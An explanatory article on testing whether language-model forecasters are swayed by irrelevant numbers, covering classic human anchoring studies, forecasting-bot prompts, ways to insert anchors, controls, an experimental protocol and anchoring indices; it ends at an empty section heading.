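# Numerical anchoring in language-model forecasters: tests, results and consequences

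## What is anchoring, and how do language models make forecasts?

Anchoring is a shift in a numerical judgement towards a recently seen number, called the anchor, when the information in that number does not justify the shift. Psychologists have studied the effect in people since the 1970s, in estimates of distances, populations, house prices and the chance of war.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make numerical judgements too, including probabilities for elections, company filings and stock prices. The text accompanying a forecasting question usually contains many numbers. A good forecaster uses those that are evidence about the outcome, such as a market price or last week's value, and ignores those that aren't, such as the output of a random-number generator. Moving a forecast towards an irrelevant number makes it less accurate on average. To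 test whether language models make this mistake, researchers use experimental designs from the earlier work on people.

### Anchoring in people

*Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Scott Plous, describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring, which dates from 1974. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

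The result is striking because the wheel's number was an irrelevant anchor. It carried no information about the membership of the United Nations, so if people had answered rationally, the two groups would have differed only by chance. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them, adjust up or down, and stop too early. Later psychologists have used "anchoring" for the experimental procedure, the shift in the answers, and this supposed mental process. The shift is the sense that matters for language models, since an experimenter can measure it without knowing what happens inside the forecaster.

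The two medians show that the groups differed, but not how far each had moved from the answer it would have given without a wheel. To measure such shifts, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), added a calibration group that estimated a set of quantities without seeing an anchor. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors in comparison questions for two other groups, which made the anchors about equally extreme for every quantity. The calibration group's estimates also let them convert each anchored answer into a percentile, so they could pool results for quantities in different units.

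The subjects were 156 psychology students at Berkeley, who estimated 15 quantities. For the length of the Mississippi, the median estimate without an anchor was 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among students who first considered whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who considered 2,000 miles. The medians differed by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930. The ratio of these differences, about 0.62, is the anchoring index that later sections use. The river is more than 2,000 miles long, so the high anchor made the estimates more accurate, but this still counts as anchoring. The effect was large for quantities that students knew little about, such as the number of babies born per day, and small for the distance from San Francisco to New York.

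All of these questions had answers that someone could look up, whereas Plous asked for a forecast. In a study published in 1989, he gave more than 2,000 people versions of a survey on the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, collecting responses between January 1985 and May 1987. Before giving an estimate, one group judged whether the chance was greater or less than 1%, and another made the same judgement about 90%, or 99% in one version. A third group gave only an estimate. Estimates were lower with the low anchor than with no anchor, and higher with the high anchor. Asking for the chance that war would not happen, instead of the chance that it would, made no significant difference, and people who knew or worried more about the subject did not seem to be less affected by the anchors. The survey did not present the anchors as random, though, so some respondents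 may have taken them as hints about a sensible answer.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article also describes a less famous experiment that resembles modern forecasting questions. For each of 24 quantities, one group of subjects named a value that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling below, or only a 10% chance of exceeding. A second group was given the median of those values for each quantity and stated the odds that the truth was above or below it. Without bias, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman thought these subjects had started from the value in the question, or from even odds, and had not adjusted far enough. The first group was also inaccurate, since the outcomes to which it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. Still, turning a quantity into a threshold changed the beliefs that people reported, and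 many forecasting questions ask about a threshold (for example, "Will the index close above such a value?").

Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) let estate agents tour a house in Tucson with an appraised value of $135,000, and gave them ten-page files that differed only in the listing price. The agents' mean estimate of the appraised value was $114,204 when the listing price was $119,900, and $128,754 when it was $149,900. Part of that difference may have been reasonable, because a listing price is informative, but only about one agent in ten named it among their three main considerations.

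### How firm the human effect is

Anchoring through a comparison question replicated well in the 2010s, when large repeat studies failed to reproduce many other well-known findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project, a collaboration of psychologists in many countries, tried to reproduce 13 effects with about 5,000 participants, and its four anchoring questions showed the effect clearly. The raw differences between the high and low groups were smaller than in 1995 on every question, but the standardised effect, which divides the difference by the spread of the answers, was larger. Participants in the replication read a true statement that the quantity was above or below the anchor, instead of having to compare the two themselves. That statement gives a little information about the answer, so the replication is not a pure test of irrelevant numbers.

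Results are less consistent when people can see that the anchor is random. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for each of six products, and then asked for the most they would pay. The digits strongly predicted the answers for every product. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tried a version with 79 students in Los Angeles, in which dice set the anchor in plain view and the students named selling prices, and found no anchoring effect. Konstantinos Ioannidis and Theo Offerman (2020), also using dice, found no effect for a bottle of wine. Visible dice may make the anchor's irrelevance too obvious, or selling may differ from buying, but nobody has settled which explanation is right. These experiments test how people value things rather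 than how they estimate facts, so they do not overturn the wheel result, but they suggest that small details of presentation matter.

The evidence for anchoring is weakest when people see a number but aren't asked to compare it with anything. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that such a number could still shift a judgement. In one of their studies, people predicted sales of a new phone whose model name was either P17 or P97. A replication of that study with a much larger sample found no effect. If language models resemble people, their forecasts should shift clearly when the prompt requires a comparison with the anchor, and little or not at all when an unrelated number appears in the text.

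### How a language-model forecaster works

A language model continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selecting one, adding it to the passage and repeating. To get a forecast, someone writes a passage (the prompt) that ends with a request for a probability or a quantity, and reads the number from the continuation.

Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and for bots, has published the prompt behind its own bots. The prompt first casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. It then gives the question, a paragraph of background, and the resolution criteria, which are the rules for what counts as a yes, with their fine print. Next it provides many paragraphs of news, collected and summarised by a search service, and today's date. The model must write down how much time remains, what the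 outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario each for a no and for a yes. The prompt then reminds the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. The model must end its answer with a probability from 0 to 100%.

Any of these parts can contain a number. The question may set a threshold, the background may give last year's figure, and the news may include a poll result, a price or someone else's forecast.

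Simpler forecasters omit the news search, while others do much more research. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament against 172 other bots, runs several kinds of research in parallel, including one that takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the question. It then combines the results of several runs. A model selects its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield 30% on one run and 40% on the next. Many builders therefore take the median over several runs or several models. This limits the effect of one stray answer but doesn't correct a shift common to all the runs, which a number in their shared prompt could cause.

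Forecasting questions come in two main types. "Will OpenAI file an initial registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026?" is a binary question, which resolves yes or no and which the forecaster answers with a probability. "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in the first quarter of 2026?" is a numeric question, which the forecaster answers with a quantity or, in the tournaments, a distribution over possible quantities. The difference matters for anchoring because an anchor of 300,000 vehicles on the Tesla question is on the same scale as the answer, so we can see directly whether the answer has moved towards it. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2022) used numeric questions like this to test players of a mobile forecasting game. On a binary question, the answer is a percentage, but the numbers in the text may be on other scales, such as dates, dollars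 or seats in a parliament.

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts on binary questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a model gives an event an 80% chance, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

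### How good the forecasts are

By late 2026 the best of these systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in the latest round of the Metaculus tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, where zero means equal performance, and this lead could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

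Only the best bots nearly tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals, ranked individually, beat every bot. Metaculus broke down the spring round's scores by question type. The bot team was slightly behind on the 63 binary questions and slightly ahead on the 21 numeric ones, but these samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

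Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable there from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Most of the leading systems are specialised, with search and aggregation built around a model. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

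Scores like these don't show whether a bot anchored on a number in its prompt, because a tournament grades only the forecast the bot made with that number present. Testing for anchoring requires changing the number, keeping the rest of the text the same, and asking again.

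## How can an irrelevant number be put into a forecasting question?

The simplest anchoring test compares two prompts that are identical except that one contains an extra number. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote an early standard version in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which tests 20 language models for 30 biases. The model plays a manager who has to allocate a resource. In one example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company allocates a budget for promoting a new service. The control prompt describes the situation and asks for an allocation level, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. Just before this request, the treatment prompt adds a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

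The researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to write the situations without numbers, so the anchor was the only figure apart from the answer options. They let each tested model reason freely before it chose an answer. They also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, since models tend to favour options in certain positions.

Forecasting needs a few changes to this template. Options ten points apart would hide a shift from 61% to 64%, so the forecaster should be able to answer with any percentage. The treatment prompt doesn't explain where the 87 came from, so a model could reasonably take it as a hint about a normal allocation. The treatment prompt also adds a question along with the number, and either could cause a difference between the two answers.

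### Four ways to insert a number

The examples below use an invented question about an invented airline. This is the unchanged prompt:

> Will Corvane Air begin scheduled flights between Leeds and Porto before 1 March 2027?
>
> Background: Corvane Air is a regional airline based in Leeds. In October it announced a route to Porto and is now waiting for landing slots there.
>
> Give the probability of a yes, from 0% to 100%. End with a line in the form "Forecast: X%".

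The last paragraph resembles the plain request in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The fixed last line lets a program collect the answers.

The most direct way to add an anchor is a comparison question about a number declared random, placed before the request for a forecast:

> A random-number generator produced the number 86. Is the probability of a yes higher or lower than 86%? Answer that first, then give your forecast.

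This comparison question is the closest equivalent of Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. It makes the model treat 86% as a possible answer, and comparison questions produce the most reliable anchoring in people, so a model that doesn't shift here is unlikely to shift under weaker versions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used this method on factual quantities, with anchors that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. The sample wording includes the source of the number but no instruction to ignore it, because the experiment would then measure how well that instruction works as a countermeasure.

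A weaker version puts the number in an unrelated sentence and asks for no comparison:

> A phone on a table in Leeds has 86% of its battery left.

An irrelevant number can simply be shown to the model, to test whether its presence alone affects the forecast. The evidence for anchoring in people is weakest in this kind of test. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) used it on Jev, a model that returns scores and choices instead of text. They placed one sentence about the sum of two dice before a description of a shoplifting case, then asked Jev to sentence the defendant to between three and nine months.

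The number can also go into the background text, where a forecaster expects to find evidence:

> Background: Corvane Air is a regional airline based in Leeds. Its in-flight magazine runs to 86 pages. In October it announced a route to Porto, and it is now waiting for landing slots there.

Of the four methods, this one produces prompts most like those that working forecasters receive, which contain paragraphs of news and figures. It tests whether the model can separate relevant from irrelevant information without being told which is which. This probably gets harder as the irrelevant information gets closer to the subject. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, asked models factual questions, such as the birthplace of the basketball player Julius Erving, and added passages that didn't contain the answer. Passages linking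 Erving to the wrong city misled the models more often than passages about someone else. They studied text rather than numbers, and the models are now old, but their result is a reason to test numbers that vary in how closely they relate to the topic. But a number closely related to the topic is rarely completely irrelevant. The size of Corvane's fleet would be evidence about a new route, and even a thick magazine might be weak evidence of a larger airline.

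Finally, the number can be someone's forecast:

> Another forecaster puts the probability of a yes at 86%.

The other forecaster's number is relevant to the question, because they may know something that the background leaves out. A rational reader with no better information would move at least a little towards 86%. This holds even if the experimenter made the number up, because the model can't tell. A shift here measures how much weight the model gives to an unnamed person's opinion, and a later section discusses how much is reasonable. The method is still useful for comparison with the others. Jhang attributed the same numbers to a random-number generator in some prompts and to a reliable reference source in others, then subtracted one anchoring index from the other. If a model's answers move equally in both cases, the source of the number isn't affecting the size of the shift.

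Researchers can get very different results depending on which of these methods they choose. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor (comparative, embedded and incidental), five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who reported only one version could therefore have claimed strong anchoring, no anchoring, or movement away from the anchor. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor.

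### Controls

The unchanged question gives the model's forecast without an anchor. It isn't enough as a control, because every method above adds words as well as a number, and the words alone may move the forecast. Mentioning a phone battery might make the model more cautious, or asking for a comparison might make it reason for longer.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a score presented as coming from an earlier evaluation, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. Seven of the eight models gave clearly lower average scores with the third prompt than with the first, and the largest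 drop was 0.71 points.

The whole drop can't be attributed to the earlier score. On one creative-writing text that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full template, so almost a third of the drop occurred before any score appeared. The remaining 0.44 points can't be attributed to the score alone either, because the full template also added the attempt number and changed the layout. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that separating these effects would require a matched template containing an irrelevant number.

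Their results on a second text, a summary, show that one of the two effects can occur without the other. With the ordinary full template, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher, as anchoring predicts. After the researchers added a warning to disregard the earlier score, its value made almost no difference, but the average was still 0.46 points lower than with the same warning and no template. If they had compared only the full template with the plain prompt, they would have seen a similar drop with or without the warning and missed that the earlier score's value had almost no effect once the warning was added.

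The remedy is a version of each insertion with the number taken out and as little else changed as possible. For the airline question, these would work:

| Insertion | Version without a number |
|---|---|
| Comparison question | A random-number generator produced a number. Is the probability of a yes high or low? Answer that first, then give your forecast. |
| Unrelated sentence | A phone on a table in Leeds has some of its battery left. |
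| Background text | It publishes an in-flight magazine. |
| Someone's forecast | Another forecaster has also answered this question. |

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, included a control of this kind in a proofreading experiment. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 0.16 errors too many when the prompt asked whether a passage had errors, and 0.72 too many when the prompt stated that it had errors. It reported 1.98 too many when the prompt stated an exact number that was two above the truth. About 0.55 of the total rise of 1.81 therefore appeared without any number in the prompt. (The number in this experiment was a false statement by the user, not an irrelevant anchor, so only the design carries over.)

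Yang also gave each model a number two below the truth for the same passages. This comparison is the most useful because the two prompts differ only in the number, so subtracting one answer from the other removes any effect of the surrounding words. The judge study had no such pair on either side of the normal score. Every earlier score was below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so a model that simply became harsher towards revised texts would have produced the same fall in the average. For the airline question, the low version would replace 86 with 14 everywhere.

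Experiments that use high and low anchors still need the other controls, because the difference between the two forecasts doesn't show which anchor caused it. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models shifted more towards high anchors than towards low ones. Experimenters can detect this asymmetry only by comparing each anchored forecast with one made without a number. Two anchors are also too few to show how the response changes across a range of numbers. In the Jev experiment, the average sentence fell as the dice sum rose from 2 to 4, then generally increased from 5 onwards.

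The anchor's unit matters too. The phone battery is at 86%, the same unit as the forecast, so the model could treat it as a candidate answer or copy it. "A shop in Leeds sold 86 sandwiches this morning" contains the same number, but the model would have to turn it into a percentage before it made sense as an answer. If only the battery level moves the forecast, the effect depends on the number looking like an answer. If the sandwich count moves it as well, the many dates, prices and vote counts in ordinary news text could also be a problem. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) introduced the SynAnchors question set, which includes pairs with mismatched units, such as a count of phone notifications before a question about how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter.

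Finally, experimenters can vary where the number appears in the prompt. A number in the first line might have a different effect from the same number just before the answer, so an experimenter who tests only one position could mistake an effect of position for an effect of the number itself. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, put anchors in eight positions among filler sentences and reported larger shifts for earlier positions in 12 models. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the pattern may not hold for current ones, but the method is easy to copy.

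### Which questions to use

An irrelevant number is unlikely to shift a model's estimate when the model can already give the correct answer, which is a serious problem for tests on known facts. Jhang screened the factual questions in advance and found that three of the six model set-ups (GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash) could answer too many of them correctly. Jhang therefore dropped the formal anchoring tests for all three and reported their results only descriptively.

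Questions about the future avoid this if the model has no access to the outcome. The usual rule depends on the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) counts a question as clean if it resolves after the cutoff and as open to leakage if it resolves before. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, is stricter and drops any question that was already open before the cutoff, because early news about it may be in the training data. It applies the rule separately to each model, since a question can be safe for one and compromised for another.

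Even when questions are recent, their actual dates need to be compared with the model's training cutoff. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would run to completion. A common check for a drop in accuracy on the trials with the newest results suggested that the models had not memorised outcomes. Yet every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before the Claude model's training cutoff, and the models could name most of the trials by their registry identifiers. Resolution dates can also be misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset concerned events that had resolved early, so they required no forecasting.

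Questions that nobody can answer yet are safest. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out a drawback, which is that each question expires when it resolves. This is less of a problem for measuring anchoring than for measuring accuracy, because an experimenter measures anchoring by comparing forecasts with one another and can finish in a day, long before the outcomes are known. The outcomes are needed only to work out how much the shift in forecasts would reduce accuracy.

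The set should include questions with low, middling and high unanchored forecasts. If the unanchored forecast is 2%, a low anchor can hardly reduce it, and a high one may have little effect because the model is so confident. Owusu and Feldman found that less confident models moved more, whether or not their answers were right. A set made up mostly of near-certain questions would therefore make a model look more resistant to anchoring than it is. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked for a similar distortion at the top of their scoring scale by looking separately at the 60 combinations of model and text whose normal score was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of them.

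Famous anchoring questions are poor test material because descriptions of the experiments are widespread online and so probably in the training data. A model that recognises the wheel of fortune might recall the true share of African countries in the United Nations, correct for a bias it has read about, or reproduce the published answers. These would distort the result in different directions. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev on another classic problem, which checks whether people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 attempts and an edited version wrongly in all 500. A classic question is still useful for checking that the test can detect anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) includes the African question as a positive control of this kind, alongside new versions about Asian, South American and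 French-speaking countries. A model can't recall the answer to a question about a future event, but it could still recognise the set-up, so it is better to leave the wheel out of the prompt as well.

### Starting without search

Experimenters should switch search off at first, so that they control every word the model receives. With search on, two runs may retrieve different articles, and those articles contain other numbers, perhaps including a market price. They may even reveal the outcome of a resolved question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that an audit of a system designed to block such leaks still flagged at least one search result for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

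Results without search may not carry over to a forecaster that uses it, though. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The order affected nine models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points when they searched for themselves. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the experiment detected no effect for nine of the ten. "Anchoring" in that paper means the influence of the first document, not of a number, but the difference between the two conditions is large enough that numerical anchoring needs a separate test with search on.

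### How a number becomes informative by accident

An anchor is irrelevant only if the experimenter chose it without regard to the outcome and the prompt gives no good reason to infer otherwise. A comparison question that doesn't explain where its number came from, as in the Malberg template, fails the second condition, because people seldom ask whether a quantity is above 87% without some reason for picking 87. Stating in the prompt that the number is random mostly solves this problem.

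The first condition is easier to break without noticing. Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt said they came from a random-number generator, but they were all fairly close to the truth, so a model with no information about the answer would often have become more accurate by following them. The difference between the high and low versions still measures anchoring fairly, but the accuracy of the anchored answers doesn't show how much anchoring reduces accuracy. A forecasting experiment would have the same problem if it placed its anchors 20 points above and below the crowd forecast. Drawing the numbers from a real generator is safer and also makes the prompt truthful.

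The irrelevant number can also match a figure in the question by coincidence. If the question asks whether a party will win more than 86 seats, 86 is no longer an arbitrary number. A model that is given the high and low versions in one conversation may infer the purpose of the experiment, so each prompt needs a new session with no memory of the others.

### A protocol to run

The following experiment puts these parts together for binary questions.

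1. Collect about 150 unresolved binary questions that opened after the latest training cutoff among the models. Remove crowd forecasts, market prices and other people's probabilities from the background text, and confirm that none of the events has already happened.

2. Put each question into the format of the airline prompt and ask each model for a forecast five times, with search off. For each model, pick 20 questions with average forecasts below 25%, 20 between 25% and 75%, and 20 above 75%. Don't use these trial forecasts again. Some questions will have landed in the outer groups by chance, and their forecasts will drift back towards the middle on the next run even without an anchor.

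3. For each question, draw a low number between 5 and 25 and a high number between 75 and 95 with a random-number generator. Redraw any number that already appears in the question or background.

4. Write five insertions: the comparison question, the phone battery, the sandwiches, a sentence within the background, and another person's forecast. Make three versions of each, with the low number, the high number and no number. With the unchanged prompt, this gives 16 prompts per question.

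5. Before collecting any data, publish the plan. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the rule for refusals and unreadable answers, and all earlier trials, including how many wordings the experimenter tried. A workable rule for unreadable answers is Jhang's, which allows one retry and keeps the first valid response.

6. Run each prompt ten times per model, in random order and in separate sessions, with search and other tools off. For the battery and the sandwiches, put the sentence at the top of the prompt in five runs and just before the request for a forecast in the other five. The total is 9,600 calls per model (60 questions, 16 prompts, ten runs). The next section explains why the repeats are necessary.

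7. Repeat the experiment with search results added. First run one search per question, save the results and paste the same text into all 16 prompts. Then let the model search for itself, and keep a record of every page it opens and every probability or price it finds there.

8. For each insertion, subtract the average forecast with the low number from the average with the high number. This is the effect of the number itself. Then subtract the forecast for the unchanged prompt from the forecast for the version without a number, which gives the effect of the added words. Report the results for all five insertions, including those that show nothing. If a model doesn't move even for another person's forecast, check whether its written reasoning mentions the number at all before concluding that it resists anchors.

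## How is the shift measured and told apart from random variation?

Suppose a model answers the Corvane Air question ten times after a comparison with 10% and ten times after a comparison with 90%, and its forecasts average 34% and 40%, respectively. To interpret the six-point difference, we need to know how large it is relative to the distance between the anchors and how easily it could have arisen by chance.

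### The anchoring index and its variants

The usual measure of size is the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995:

> Anchoring index = (answer with high anchor − answer with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

In the example, the index is (40 − 34) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.075, so the forecast moved by 7.5% of the distance between the anchors. An index above 1 means the answers were further apart than the anchors. Yasseri and Reher report an average index of 0.49 for the 1995 experiment.

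The index becomes unstable when the anchors are close together. If two averages differ by two percentage points by chance, the index is 0.025 with anchors of 10% and 90%, but 0.5 with anchors of 48% and 52%. A question about Tesla's share price in Yasseri and Reher's forecasting game used anchors of $326.00 and $343.55, so a difference of $4 between the groups, about 1% of the price, would give an index of 0.23.

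For groups of people, Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentile method avoids this problem. It doesn't transfer easily to a single model, because the 15th and 85th percentiles of the model's repeated answers may be the same number. A wide range fixed in advance is more practical.

For quantities, Jhang used a logarithmic version:

> Log index = [ln(answer with high anchor) − ln(answer with low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

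With anchors of 60 and 135 and answers of 85 and 100, the log index is 0.163 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.20. The ordinary index is also 0.20 here, but the two can differ a lot when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and answers of 50 and 150, the ordinary index is 0.10 and the log index is 0.24. The log index compares ratios, which suits quantities like populations and sales, where an estimate of twice the true value is about as serious an error as an estimate of half. It doesn't work with zero or negative values, so it is unsuitable for temperatures in Celsius or company profits.

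For probabilities, the equivalent uses log-odds:

> Log-odds index = [L(answer with high anchor) − L(answer with low anchor)] ÷ [L(high anchor) − L(low anchor)], where L(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In the airline example, the log-odds of the two forecasts are −0.663 and −0.405, and those of the anchors are −2.197 and 2.197. The index is therefore 0.258 ÷ 4.394, or about 0.059. That is close to the 0.075 on the probability scale, but the two measures diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%:

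| Forecast with 10% anchor | Forecast with 90% anchor | Index on probability scale | Index in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 53% | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| 34% | 40% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.075 | 0.457 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.013 | 0.160 |

A move from 1% to 7% makes an event seven times as likely, which matters a great deal to someone insuring against it, but it is only six points on the probability scale. The log-odds scale, however, can exaggerate trivial changes. If a model answers in whole percentages, its smallest possible rise from 1% is to 2%, and that step alone gives a log-odds index of 0.16. It therefore makes sense to report results on both scales.

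Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers replace them with slightly less extreme values. In an experiment on base rates, Jhang raised every answer below 0.5% to 0.5% and lowered every answer above 99.5% to 99.5%. The choice of limit can affect the measured shift more than the anchoring does. If a forecast moves from 0% to 3%, the log-odds index is 0.41 with a limit of 0.5% and 0.78 with a limit of 0.1%.

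Some experiments use only one anchor and compare the answer with an unanchored one:

> One-anchor index = (anchored answer − unanchored answer) ÷ (anchor − unanchored answer)

This index includes any effect of the words around the number, and it depends heavily on the model's unanchored forecast. If that forecast is 85% and the anchor is 90%, a chance rise of one point gives an index of 0.2. Yang had a related problem in the proofreading experiment, where the index compared each prompt with the plain one. Two Gemini models scored at most 0.187 and 0.120, while GPT-5.4 scored as high as 1.928. But the Gemini models reported too few errors even when the prompt supplied a count, so Yang does not treat their low scores as clear evidence of resistance.

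Yasseri and Reher needed to compare flight times with share prices, so they divided both the anchors and the answers by the spread of the control group:

> Stimulus = |high anchor − low anchor| ÷ standard deviation of the control group's answers
>
> Response = |median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor| ÷ the same standard deviation

The response grew with the stimulus and then levelled off. A modified response, which divides by the average spread of the two anchored groups instead, was largest for stimuli of about two to five standard deviations. It fell for larger stimuli because players who saw extreme numbers disagreed more with one another.

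These measures work less well for language models. The spread of a human control group shows how much people disagree, but the spread of one model's repeated answers shows only how random its output is. That spread may be close to zero, and dividing by it then makes a tiny shift look very large. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found almost no spread across 30 runs in 78 of 108 control conditions with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

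Using absolute values is a problem too, because a move away from the anchor counts the same as a move towards it, and random differences never cancel out. If the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.7 points, its absolute value will average about 2.1 points even with no anchoring.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) measured the probability that a model assigned to each candidate answer, which avoids sampling noise. It reports the change in the expected answer, where a negative sign means a move towards the low anchor, and the total variation distance, which measures how much the whole set of probabilities changed. The distance does not show direction, but it can detect changes that the expected answer misses, such as when an anchor makes a model more confident without changing its average answer.

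### Random variation between runs

If a model's forecasts for one question have a standard deviation of *s* across runs, and each anchor gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

> Standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)

With a standard deviation of 6 points and ten runs per anchor, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. The six-point difference in the airline example is 2.2 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 11.6 points. The model probably did anchor on this question, but the index could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.145. With a single run per anchor, the standard error would be 8.5 points, too large to detect a six-point difference. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

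The simplest way to find the noise floor is to run the unchanged prompt twice and compare the answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test, because two samples from the same model should show no difference beyond noise.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured random variation in forecasters that search a news archive before answering. They ran a system built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, twice on 500 questions with different random seeds. Although each forecast was the median of five samples, the two forecasts for a question differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of forecasts flipped from one side of 50% to the other. An experimenter who ran this system once with an anchor and once without, and then counted flips, could report a 12% effect even if the anchor changed nothing.

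Lu and Zhang also ran a placebo test, in which they added five balanced articles about the topic to each question. The average forecast rose by 0.036 in the same system, and by 0.070 and 0.029 in two others. The rise of 0.036 can't be compared with the noise floor of 0.06, because the noise floor is an average of absolute differences, whereas the placebo figures keep their signs. Random rises and falls therefore mostly cancel over 500 questions, leaving a systematic effect of adding text. Rerunning the unchanged prompt can't reveal that effect, so an anchoring experiment also needs the versions without a number.

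Current models vary less when they forecast without search. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, four models forecast the completion of 150 cancer trials six times each, and each model's median standard deviation per trial was about 2 points. With that standard deviation, ten runs per anchor give a standard error of 0.9 points for the difference between two anchors.

That median hides some erratic behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same forecast all six times in 43% of the trials, but in 21% its answers jumped between 0% and 100%. If one run in ten jumps like this, the average changes by 10 points, which is more than the shift in the airline example. It is therefore worth looking at the individual answers and checking whether the medians show the same shift as the means.

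A forecaster that looks stable in summary figures can still vary a lot between runs. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five full reruns of a forecasting system on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it. The standard deviation was below 10 points for 94–96% of the questions. That is reassuring for someone who wants a usable forecast, but detecting a six-point shift on a question with a standard deviation just under 10 points would take far more than ten runs per anchor.

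*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. Differences between responses accounted for about 96% of the variance, and differences between repeated calls for only 4%. If the variance of forecasts on binary questions split the same way, and their overall standard deviation were 30 points, the run-to-run standard deviation would still be 6 points.

### Why the question is the unit of analysis

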